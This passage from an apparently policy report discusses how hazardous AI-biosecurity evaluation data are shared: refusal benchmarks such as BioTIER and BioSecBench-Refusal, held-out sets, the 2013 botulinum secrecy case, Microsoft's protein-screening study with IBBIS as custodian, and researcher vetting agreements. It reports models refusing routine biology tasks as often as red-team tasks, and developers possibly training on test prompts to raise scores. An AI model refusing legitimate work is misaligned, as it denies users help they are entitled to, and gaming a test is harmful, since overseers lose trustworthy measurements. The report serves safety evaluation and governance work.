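Unlearning requires a collection of text on the subjects to be removed. For biology, Li and colleagues gathered the published papers they had used to write the questions. They put the questions online but gave out this collection only on request. The papers were already public, so the restriction protected only the experts' selection of them. SecureBio, which had helped build the benchmark, ran the request form. Applicants gave their affiliations and listed every collaborator who might have access to the collection, including the principal investigator if they were academics. They agreed not to share it with anyone else without permission.

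### Sharing the whole set on request

SecureBio was much more restrictive with its own benchmark, which it released in July 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model answers or refuses a request, rather than what the model knows. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts, and reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds.

The prompts fall into three risk sets:

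- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers the narrow range of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for everyone, except specially vetted researchers who are checking the safeguards.
- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) covers dual-use research of concern. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including harmless questions that come close to a dangerous subject. Models should always answer these.

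The sets concern which users an AI model should answer. SecureBio restricts access to the whole benchmark, including the harmless prompts. Marshall and colleagues offer their data on reasonable request to organisations "with a track record in AI safety research", and ask anyone who wants to run the benchmark to email SecureBio. They also held back one set during development so that they could later detect leaks and contamination.

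The public gets the scores, on a tracker that SecureBio plans to update as new models appear, and a fairly detailed account of how the benchmark works. One notable omission is the name of a theme in the highest-risk set, which Marshall and colleagues replaced with a code because most of the 52 models they tested answered every prompt on it. Readers learn that developers share a weakness without learning which subject it concerns. This is a sensible way to handle an attention hazard, since a developer that needs to fix the problem can ask for the details.

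The case for restricting the 144 harmless prompts is weaker. Publishing them would let developers train on them, but also let any biologist judge whether they are really harmless. Most of the models already answer more than 98% of them, so publishing a few dozen would probably have little downside.

### Publishing two examples

Two American companies, LatchBio and American Wetware, also released a refusal benchmark in July 2026, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). It tests AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 evaluations. In the 61 routine tasks, the agent receives a legitimate analysis adapted from published research. The other 46 are red-team tasks, fictional requests that seem innocent but conceal a hazard in the attached data.

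The researchers published one task of each kind, with its prompt and descriptive labels. They hold the full set "under restricted access", which they describe as accepted practice in biosecurity, but they don't say how to request access. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* points readers to a public website with the results and interactive records of agents at work. Such records can show whether an agent refused for a good reason, but they can also reveal the task, so a publisher has to check them as carefully as it checks the questions.

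### What each kind of access lets a reviewer check

A reader who sees none of the questions can still check some things. Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and software three times on each of 107 tasks, for a total of 5,136 runs, but only 4,627 produced a verdict they could score. They counted the rest, about a tenth, as runs that no filter had blocked, so the published refusal rates may be slightly low.

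With two examples, a reviewer can also judge whether the tasks seem realistic and the instructions are clear. That is one more sample question than the STREAM reporting standard calls for, but two examples are almost useless for checking a score, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a model would refuse half of all possible tasks of a certain kind. A test contains only some of those tasks, so the measured rate will differ from 50% by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

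- With 107 tasks, it is √(0.25/107), or about 0.05. That is 5 percentage points, so most tests of this size would give a result between 40% and 60%.
- With two tasks, it is √(0.25/2), or about 0.35, which is 35 percentage points. The result can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and half the time it would be 0% or 100%.

The two published tasks are of different kinds, so the reviewer has only one task for estimating each refusal rate. The tasks may also not be typical, because the researchers chose them.

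The full set has limits too. Wintermute and colleagues found that many of the combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as red-team tasks. For a true refusal rate of 50%, the standard error is about 6 points on the 61 routine tasks, 7 on the 46 red-team tasks, and 10 on the difference between them, so a gap of less than about 20 points for any one combination could be luck. The researchers found the same pattern in nearly every combination, which is more convincing, but every combination was given the same tasks. If the routine tasks contained unusually alarming words, every result would shift in the same direction.

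The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and benchmark questions often are not. For the four models that did best at refusing BioTIER's dangerous prompts, a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the mistakes. When mistakes cluster like this, a benchmark effectively has fewer independent questions than its total. Running each question several times does not solve the problem, because a model that refuses a task once will often refuse it again. Treating all 321 results from three runs of 107 tasks as independent would wrongly shrink the standard error to about 3 points.

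| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | Methods, totals and margins of error | The quality of the questions |
| Two examples | The style and apparent realism of those tasks | The scores, and whether the examples are typical |
| A full set of public proxies | Every question and answer, and the scores of any model still available | The link between the proxies and the real hazard |
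| The full restricted set | The same, and whether each item is in the right risk category | Whether the developer trained on the questions |
| Scores on a held-out set | Whether a model does worse on questions it cannot have seen | The quality and secrecy of the held-out questions |

Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that sorting prompts into risk categories requires subjective judgement and that borderline cases may remain. A virologist who read all 542 prompts might think that some in the middle category were ordinary laboratory questions, and a model that answered those would then look less careless. Wintermute and colleagues go further and argue that there is no single correct pattern of refusals, because the acceptable risk depends on who uses the model and for what. A reader who cannot see the tasks has to accept the makers' view of which ones a model should refuse.

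Reviewers also need to know when each score was measured. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after their first runs, with the same prompts and grading method. Three of the models' refusal rates on the dangerous prompts had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, and two of those three rates had fallen. A reviewer who cannot reproduce an old score has not necessarily found a mistake, because the developer may have changed the safeguards since.

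Running a restricted benchmark creates more material that needs to be restricted. A reviewer who puts 398 dangerous prompts to a permissive model gets a file of answers that may be more hazardous than the prompts, so the terms of access should cover the answers too.

### Leaks and training on the test

Anyone who holds a restricted question can leak it, and the maker cannot undo the leak. Sometimes the text turns up on a website. Otherwise, the best evidence of a leak is a gap in scores. If a model correctly refuses 95% of the prompts that outsiders have received but only 60% of comparable prompts in the held-out set, it was probably trained on the first group.

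Ordinary testing also exposes questions, because an evaluator has to send them to the company when a model runs only on that company's computers. SecureBio tested models from ten developers, so some of those developers have already received its questions. An agreement can forbid a company to keep the questions or train on them, but an outsider would have difficulty confirming that it complied.

A developer may also train on a refusal benchmark with good intentions. SecureBio hopes that the benchmark in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* will show developers which gaps to patch. But a developer that trains its model on the exact prompts may teach it to refuse those wordings without making it much better at recognising the subject. A benchmark's score therefore becomes less trustworthy the more it helps developers improve their models, unless someone writes new questions.

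Between May and July, the refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose by 28 points for one of the models that SecureBio tested twice. The score alone could not show whether the developer had improved the safeguards or trained on the test. Marshall and colleagues also found that nearly all the refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in May, so the developer had evidently added a filter. A held-out set would help to show whether such a filter also catches dangerous requests outside the benchmark.

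A held-out set can reveal contamination of the public set only if the two sets have similar questions. The 122 private WMDP questions would be a poor choice because the team picked them out for being hazardous. A model might do worse on them because the public set was contaminated or because the private questions are harder. Each time an evaluator runs a held-out set on a company's computers, the company also has another opportunity to record it, so the makers need to keep writing replacements.

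### Proxies that drift and tests that become too easy

The evidence that WMDP's public questions are a proxy for more dangerous ones is from 2024 and concerns small models. It is also fairly imprecise, because the standard error on 122 questions is about 4.5 points at a true score of 50%. The comparison could therefore have missed a moderate difference between the public and private sets.

The match may have weakened since then. Li and colleagues wrote many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, and they warned that a model might have memorised the facts without understanding them. They also warned that a fixed set of questions cannot anticipate new threats, and that relying on it alone could give "a false sense of model safety". A developer that uses unlearning to remove only the knowledge in the public questions could also lower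 its model's score while leaving more hazardous knowledge in place.

Drift would widen the gap between scores on the public and private questions, but only people who hold the private questions can check for this. Outsiders can instead compare benchmark scores with results from more realistic tests. Marshall and colleagues cite the novice trial by Hong and colleagues as a sign of an important gap between models' performance on benchmarks and what people can do in a laboratory, but the trial was inconclusive, so it is only weak evidence against any particular benchmark.

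A test can also become too easy, which researchers call saturation. The best model that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 already answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly. SecureBio says that by 2026 the leading models had outscored human experts on its biology tests. When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise. For example, on BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts, a model that would answer 98% of such questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish it from one that would answer 99%.

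Saturation is a particular problem for proxy questions. A low score on WMDP gave some reassurance that a model lacked dangerous knowledge, but a high score never proved that a model was dangerous. Once every leading model scores highly, the test offers almost no reassurance about any of them, and evaluators need harder questions. In biology, harder questions are likely to come closer to the real hazard, so the maker can safely publish fewer of them.

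Makers sometimes revise a test after releasing it. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the web page that announced the first release, lists 4,157 questions. The revised paper lists 3,668, with the biology section cut from 1,520 to 1,273. If a developer reports a WMDP score without stating the version, readers can't tell which questions its model answered.

### Who pays for the benchmark and who may see it

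SecureBio accepted money from part of the industry it evaluates. Marshall and colleagues report that Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving supported BioTIER, and that "several AI firms" helped offset its development costs. They state that the funders had no role in the risk categories, prompts, methods, analysis or writing, and did not review the manuscript before submission. They declare no conflict of interest.

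This statement covers the stages at which a funder could most easily have shaped the results. But the paper does not name the firms, so readers cannot compare funders' scores with those of other developers. The statement also does not cover early access. A firm that received the prompts months before its competitors would have had longer to prepare for them. SecureBio could remove much of the doubt by naming the firms and publishing the date each developer first received the prompts.

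LatchBio has a different commercial interest. Its *Latch Biosecurity* advertises audits and adversarial testing of AI models, and a benchmark result showing that safeguards are unreliable may help sell those services. The result may still be correct, but outsiders can do little to check it because only two of the 107 tasks are public.

For all three benchmarks, the process for requesting restricted material looks informal. WMDP's form told applicants to email if the text collection had not arrived within 24 hours, which suggests quick decisions with little investigation. BioTIER's makers describe eligible applicants in two ways. The paper offers its data to organisations with a record in AI safety research, while SecureBio offers the benchmark to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. A university virologist with no background in AI safety might fit the second description but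 not the first. Neither description specifies how much of a record is enough or how SecureBio verifies applicants.

An informal process has advantages when a small team receives few requests. Researchers get an answer quickly, and nobody has to set up a dedicated office, the lack of which defeated the plan to share the H5N1 papers. A short form and a promise not to pass the files on seem proportionate for a collection of published papers, but BioTIER's highest-risk prompts call for proper checks on applicants.

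The problems tend to appear later, when two similar applicants get different answers, or a critic of the benchmark is turned down and has nobody to appeal to. After a leak, the maker may find it has no complete list of who holds the questions. Makers could prevent much of this by publishing their criteria, naming the person who decides, recording every copy, and reporting each year how many requests they granted and refused.

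## Releasing restricted data through an independent custodian

A team with hazardous data can give it to a custodian, an independent body that holds the data and decides who receives it, instead of handling every request itself. In 2013, researchers who had found a new botulinum toxin did not use a custodian, and other scientists waited months or years to check their claims. Since October 2025, a nonprofit has acted as custodian for the data from a Microsoft-led study of AI and protein design.

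### The botulinum toxin of 2013

Botulinum toxins, which bacteria produce, are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat people exposed to them with antitoxin. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type, the first new one since 1970, from a baby with botulism. The team believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it, so the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, although the journal normally required authors to put sequences in a public database. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the sequence was to stay secret until someone had developed an effective antitoxin.

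Other laboratories needed to study the toxin but could not get it. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterial strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Officials from several agencies met Arnon in May 2012 and asked for the strain so they could test vaccines and antitoxins. By that September, Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at NIH, was writing to Arnon about being ready to "declare defeat".

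Academics also failed to get the sequence. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for it repeatedly, and said that even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world to diagnose patients. By Rummel's account, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied the toxin for 30 years, also asked without success. He wrote to the journal that nobody could evaluate the discovery without the materials. The editors replied that they had never meant to keep useful information from reputable scientists. They said they had expected the team to share its strains and data, but nobody was responsible for making sure that it did.

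The California department told reporters that federal agencies had asked for the secrecy, then admitted in April 2014 that they had not, which left it unclear who had wanted it. Arnon also worried that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law. The team kept the sequence off computer hard drives and deleted emails that might contain sensitive information.

The main question, whether existing antitoxin would work against the toxin, was answered less than a year after the CDC received the strain. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported in December that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile protected mice against the toxin, which turned out to be a natural hybrid of two known types. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence the same month. The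 CDC and the University of Wisconsin published their own study in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin, which she guessed might have been less potent.

The sequence was withheld for a mistaken reason, and withholding it made the mistake harder to find. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that the restrictions also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. They thought the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, and so considered the case for at least limited disclosure fairly strong.

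The California department replied that it did not usually deal with such discoveries and, seeing no immediate threat, had chosen to proceed carefully. This reasonably defends not publishing the sequence in 2013, when the team thought there was no treatment, but it does not explain why the CDC had to wait more than two years for the strain.

As a compromise, one of the journal's reviewers had suggested waiting a year or two until countermeasures existed and then publishing everything. In a 2015 commentary, Paul Keim, the former NSABB chair, approved of the redaction but argued that the team could have sent the sequence to other researchers in confidence under a signed agreement. To stop scientists from using secrecy against their competitors, he suggested giving such data to a "non-conflicted third party" or attaching a sunset clause requiring their eventual release.

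### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders to prevent people from buying the genes for dangerous proteins. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist there, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that the screening missed some proteins of concern after AI tools had redesigned them. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* on October 2, 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The project was done entirely on computers and nobody made the redesigned proteins, so how many would have been toxic is unknown.

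Horvitz brought a paper on the finding to the workshop. A White House biosecurity official there held it up and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. The team followed the usual cybersecurity practice of keeping a flaw secret until people can protect themselves against it. For ten months, the team worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and government officials. Around July 2024, it gave the details and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations.

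Fixing the screening systems took much less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft podcast that the main systems had a first fix within a week or two, and that the team had written and expanded its paper within a few months. The team then spent one and a half to two years working out what the paper could include and how to release the rest.

### Cautious reviewers and a demanding journal

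The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed with one another. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build better defences. Others thought that nobody should ever share such information, because misuse could do severe harm.

At a workshop on publishing computational biology, James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience and is one of the paper's authors, described how reviewers affected an early report of the project. According to the summary of his remarks in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), each reviewer's opinion reflected their own tolerance for risk, and the most cautious tended to have outsized influence because authors remove information until every reviewer is satisfied.

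Suppose ten people review a paper, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to any given harmless detail. If they judge independently and every objection leads to a cut, a harmless detail has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of surviving, so the paper would lose nearly two-thirds of them. Real reviewers often share the same worries, so the loss would usually be smaller, but adding reviewers still leads to more cuts.

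Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and more formal norms for deciding which ones are significant. He said argument alone seldom settles these disagreements because researchers cannot make the proteins in a laboratory to test whether they would work as weapons. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, had an easier experience. The company's outside reviewers agreed fairly readily on how to release a model, possibly because it had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That instruction is easy to copy, but it could lead reviewers to overlook dangers a few years away.

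*Science*, however, rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, and the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that the authors had withheld. According to *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025), the journal normally requires all data and code to be in the paper or in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

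The authors then considered what harm someone might do with each item and whether publishing it would make that harm any easier, given what was already public. Much of the material passed this review. Tessa Alexanian, another author, said that the final paper restored a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The authors gave the material that did not pass to a custodian.

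When an AI company publishes its own evaluation report, no journal editor can reject it for being vague. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the same workshop that many people who build biological AI tools do not care about journals and post their results online. A developer that asks cautious experts what to remove should therefore also ask someone to argue for keeping details in, preferably a person who will have to judge the evidence.

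### How the release scheme works

The custodian is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from biology without holding back research. It took on the kind of work that no agency would accept for the H5N1 papers in 2012. Horvitz describes the arrangement in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, and Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, gives more detail in the podcast.

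The authors sorted the withheld material into three tiers, according to how much each might help someone who wanted to do harm:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the same sequences, with a record of whether the screening had caught each one
- the software used in the study

A researcher who wants any of the restricted data applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. The procedure is based on the checks that DNA companies already make on their customers. Alexanian said the authors had thought less about "what gets you in" than "what gets you out", meaning that most people with a real purpose should succeed and the rules should identify those who should not. An applicant needs a reason for wanting the data, and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one.

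A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. If it refuses, the applicant receives a list of reasons and can dispute them. Rummel and Johnson had no such process in 2013, and neither BioTIER nor BioSecBench-Refusal mentions one to people who request its questions.

Approved researchers sign a usage agreement before they receive any data. Its terms vary by case and include a promise not to disclose the data. The agreement matters more here than it would if researchers could only view the data on someone else's computer, because IBBIS cannot take back a file once it has sent it.

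The scheme also allows for restrictions to end. Microsoft calls this "declassification", although no government classified the material, and says it will happen when the risks subside. The botulinum case had a fairly clear turning point, because the sequence became much less worrying once the CDC knew that the antitoxin worked. Protein screening may never have such a point, since Alexanian expects AI tools to keep improving and the screening to need further changes. An old dataset could become harmless because companies have fixed the weakness, or remain useful to an attacker because some company has not. A fixed review date for each tier would help, because a busy committee can otherwise easily leave the restrictions in place.

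If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over the data. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment, whose investment income should pay for storing the data and handling requests indefinitely. The company took the idea from the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university. An endowed custodian can still answer requests in 20 years, while researchers who promise to provide data often change jobs or stop answering emails.

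### Who holds the custodian to account

More than a year after the scheme opened, neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published the number of requests received, granted or refused. Alexanian said in 2025 that she hoped many people would get access, and that those who failed to get it would explain why. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is as welcoming as its designers intended, or whether anyone has applied. Microsoft and IBBIS could publish an annual count, with the usual waiting time and the most common reasons for refusal, without helping an attacker.

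IBBIS is also not fully independent. Alexanian, a member of its staff, is listed as a contributor to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* and so helped to write the study whose data IBBIS controls. Microsoft led the study and pays for the scheme. A scientist who suspected a serious error in the paper would have to ask IBBIS, an author's employer, for the evidence.

Nothing suggests that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, and there are good reasons for the overlap. Someone who knows the data well is better placed to judge how a particular file could be misused. An endowment also protects a custodian better than an annual grant, because a donor who dislikes a decision cannot threaten to stop paying. But Keim wanted a third party without a conflict of interest because scientists can have selfish reasons for refusing access. IBBIS could come closer to that by keeping anyone who co-wrote the paper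 out of decisions on requests and letting refused applicants appeal to somebody outside the organisation. Neither safeguard appears in Microsoft's description of the scheme.

*Science* had the most power to insist on such rules because the authors wanted to publish there. A journal has much less influence once the paper is out, although it could still attach a public note if the custodian stopped answering requests. Editors who accept a similar arrangement could require an annual report as a condition of publication.

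Governments could play a larger role. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that carry particular risks of misuse with AI. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions. A public body answers to courts and legislators in a way that a nonprofit does not, but it may also have to answer freedom-of-information requests, and researchers abroad might doubt that it would treat them equally. For data from a single company's study, a private custodian with published rules seems better.

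### Whether anyone can replicate the study

An approved scientist can obtain the sequences, screening results and software, which should in principle be enough to repeat the analysis and look for mistakes. This is a large improvement on the botulinum case, in which scientists had to sequence the genome again even though the California team already had the sequence.

Repeating the original screening test would be harder. The companies have changed their software since 2023, so a new run on the same sequences should catch far more of them. To reproduce the old result, a researcher would need the old software versions, which the companies own, as well as the sequences. Without those versions, the researcher has to rely on the recorded results in the second tier.

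No one can confirm from the files alone how dangerous the redesigned proteins would be, because the study only predicted their properties. At the National Academies workshop, Héctor García Martin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that government facilities could carry out risky experiments of this general kind under strict controls. Such experiments might improve the predictions, but they would also produce new hazardous results that someone would have to safeguard.

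A researcher who finds an error in the restricted files can announce it, but the promise of non-disclosure may prevent them from showing the public the evidence. Other scientists would then have to apply for the same files to decide who was right. The custodian could shorten such disputes by letting two or three other approved researchers check the criticism and publish a joint statement on whether it is correct.

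The data are also going out of date. Diggans would like someone to repeat the whole study about every six months, because its AI tools were already two years old when the paper appeared. A new test on current tools is more useful for current safety than an exact replication of the old one, but the archive is still useful for checking the paper and training people to design the next test.

### What it costs

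Microsoft had the time for a long deliberation and the money for a permanent endowment, but most research groups do not. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, told the workshop that such systems would cost "a lot of money". She said that independent academics and small start-ups did not have that money, and that governments would have to help pay.

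Microsoft's account does not give the size of its endowment. If a permanent fund's investments earn 4% a year after inflation, the fund must be 25 times the annual cost. A budget of $40,000 a year for handling requests, which would cover only part of one specialist's time, would require $1 million. Handling requests for ten years and then releasing or destroying the data would cost at most $400,000, even if the money earned nothing. Keim's sunset clause would therefore save money as well as limit secrecy, and it is probably the more sensible choice for many datasets because few AI test results from 2026 will still need guarding in 2060.

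Sharing a custodian can also save money, because once IBBIS has a committee, an application form and a standard agreement, a second dataset should cost much less to add than the first. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other people who held hazardous data on AI and biology. Wittmann hoped that the next team would not need another year and a half to decide what to share.

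*Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes the work of the SBRC, a consortium of biosecurity organisations founded in 2024. A weakness in one screening tool tends to appear in others, so the consortium's members have had to respond together to at least one study besides Paraphrase. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice and is setting up a standing group to coordinate future responses. These arrangements cover the confidential period before a fix, whereas IBBIS's scheme covers the years after publication.

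Cheaper systems also make it tempting to restrict too much data. Gitter argued for openness by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs, and thought researchers should consider earlier whether to do the riskiest work at all. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, raised the question of fairness and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. A researcher at a little-known university may find it harder to satisfy a committee than one at Stanford, even with equally good reasons. IBBIS is willing to accept an explanation in place of a famous affiliation, which should help, but judging how much would require looking at its decisions.

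A custodian best suits a finished AI evaluation dataset that will stay hazardous for several years and that a number of outsiders need. BioTIER's most dangerous prompts fit this description fairly well, and an outside custodian would spare SecureBio from ruling on requests from its own critics. A custodian does not suit a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, because only a few people need it, they need it within days, and the developer should be trying to block it before a committee could meet.

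## Vetting researchers and binding them by agreement

Custodians and developers who hold hazardous but unclassified data have to decide for themselves whom to trust. They usually check an applicant's identity, employer, purpose and record, and then rely on a signed agreement. The fullest public guides to this process cover two related areas, access to AI tools for biology and access to sensitive medical research data. They were not written for AI evaluation data, so some of their rules fit it badly.

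### Checking an applicant

A detailed list of checks comes from Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). It concerns AI tools that make predictions or designs in biology, and draws on the checks that DNA companies make on their customers. Carter and Butchello sort the tools into four levels of risk, and each level adds to the checks below it:

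- Level 1 (very low risk): anyone may use the tool.
- Level 2 (low): the host confirms an email address or phone number, and checks that the applicant belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools.
- Level 3 (medium): the host verifies identity more firmly, for example by video call or government ID. It also looks for signs that the applicant is part of the scientific community, such as publications, and for a reason to use the tool.
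- Level 4 (high): the applicant needs a specific project that requires the tool. The host checks grant documents, for example, or contacts someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

These checks apply to people who receive the full model. The requirements are one level lower for people who can only send it requests through an application programming interface (API), while the model stays on the host's computers. The host can watch for unusual requests and cut off access, whereas someone with the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

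Even level 4 requires less than DNA companies do when a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin. The companies often want signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.

### Asking institutions to vouch

A host that doesn't know an applicant can rely on the applicant's employer to check them. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) base a vetting scheme for users of biological AI tools on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Researchers would apply through their institution, which would confirm who they are and vouch for their purpose. The host would keep a list of institutions it trusts, and would turn away anyone convicted of a biological weapons offence or named on government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist groups and restricted companies.

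After the host grants access, software would also screen what the tool produces, and the host would look for patterns of use that do not match the stated research. A vaccine developer could easily explain a series of virus-like results, but someone who had applied to study mitochondria would face questions.

A university knows its own staff much better than an AI company does, but it may also want them to have the tool. To discourage careless endorsements, Feldman and colleagues propose that an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who broke the rules could lose access for all its researchers. That threat could make universities too cautious. Feldman and colleagues would let them sponsor independent researchers, but a university with hundreds of scientists using a tool has little reason to risk their access for an outsider. The paper treats a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign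 of risk, which seems unfair when the university may only be worried about liability.

### OpenAI's programmes for biologists

OpenAI already vets organisations that want fewer restrictions on its models. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block content associated with weapons, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse.

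OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which gives the terms of a similar programme, asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to give a research purpose that matches their institution's mission. Under the terms, providing false or outdated information is a serious breach of contract. The terms also call for ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person responsible for insider threats.

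OpenAI has further requirements for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for life-science research. The *Request access* form leads to a government ID check, and organisations must limit access to individuals with a defined, approved need. In September, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that eligible organisations worldwide could apply.

### What carries over to evaluation data

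NTI's framework, *Know Your Scientist* and OpenAI's programmes all govern access to tools or models. Their checks on identity and affiliation concern the person, so they would work almost unchanged for someone who wants to read test questions or study records, but other parts apply only by analogy.

The main difference is that a host can see every request a user sends to a model, but not what someone does with a downloaded file. A downloaded dataset is therefore like NTI's full model, while one that stays on the custodian's computers is more like an API. By that analogy, a custodian could vet applicants less strictly if they only view the data on its system.

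The tests of purpose fit reviewers less well, because a statistician who wants to check a developer's margins of error may have no laboratory, biology publications or biological research project. The statistician's earlier work on evaluations and a short statement of which claim they intend to check would be better evidence.

OpenAI may suspend a customer's access whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. This term is ordinary for customers but would be bad for reviewers, because the company could cut off a reviewer who found an embarrassing mistake. An agreement with a reviewer should limit suspension to stated security reasons and let someone outside the company hear complaints.

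### What an access agreement contains

NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) provides standard terms that can serve as a model. It covers repositories of research data that NIH runs or funds. The terms mainly protect the privacy of study participants, but NIH, like a custodian of hazardous data, has to let outside researchers use data without letting it spread. Both the researcher and an official with the power to bind the researcher's institution sign the agreement.

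NIH requires applicants for data to describe their research objectives, study design and analysis plan, and to explain how these fit any limits on the data. Approval lasts at most 12 months. Once the project ends, the researcher needs new approval to investigate another question with the same data. NIH also forbids attempts to identify the people in a dataset. For evaluation data, the equivalent would be a ban on training models on the questions or trying to reconstruct redacted details.

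The applicant must be a permanent employee at the level of professor or senior researcher, and must take responsibility for everyone else named on the request. Postdoctoral researchers and students cannot apply. Collaborators at other institutions must either submit their own request or sign the same one along with an official from their institution.

Users may not sell the data or give it to anyone outside the approved group. A researcher who changes jobs has to close the project, destroy the data and apply again from the new institution. The rule on changing jobs would be useful for AI evaluations, since a reviewer who has read one company's questions might go to work for a competitor.

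The institution must follow NIH's security practices as well as its own. Repositories must record who downloaded which data and when, so NIH can investigate a leak.

**Incident reports.** Users must report a breach or unauthorised sharing within 24 hours of identifying it, and send a detailed written account within three business days. OpenAI also sets a 24-hour limit, which includes suspected misuse. A quick report lets the owner withdraw a leaked test question.

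**Publication review.** Under NIH's standard terms, users list their publications when they renew or close a project, but they do not have to submit papers for approval. A developer has more reason than NIH to read drafts, because a single quoted test question could be hazardous. To stop the developer from suppressing criticism, a review clause could adopt SecureBio's rule against removing unfavourable results and let the reviewer publish if the developer does not reply within, say, 30 days.

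When access ends, the researcher and the institution must destroy every copy, including copies on other companies' systems. They may keep data if a law or government policy requires it, but most of the terms still apply. NIH cannot easily confirm that someone has deleted everything. A reviewer of AI evidence may need the data later to defend a published conclusion, so a custodian could keep a sealed copy for that purpose.

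If a researcher breaks the agreement, NIH can immediately revoke the researcher's or institution's access to all its controlled data and ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Losing access would badly hurt a geneticist whose career depends on these datasets but would hardly matter to a reviewer who needed one company's file once, so the signature of the reviewer's institution is especially important. OpenAI goes further and makes customers who break its terms cover the cost of other people's claims. Few small nonprofits could safely accept that risk.

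NIH's terms also allow repositories to publish the names of approved users, their institutions and their projects, so outsiders can see who has access. For weapons-related data, however, publishing names would give spies and criminals a list of people to target. Publishing only the number of users and the types of institution would be safer.

Writing such agreements can be slow and expensive. Developers and funders who spoke to Carter and Butchello complained of legal fees and asked for standard templates. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a single agreement for all federally funded biological data in the United States. For most data, researchers would only have to click to accept the terms. For some, they would have to prove their affiliation, and the most sensitive data would come with extra conditions suited to the particular risk.

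### Trusted research environments and the Five Safes

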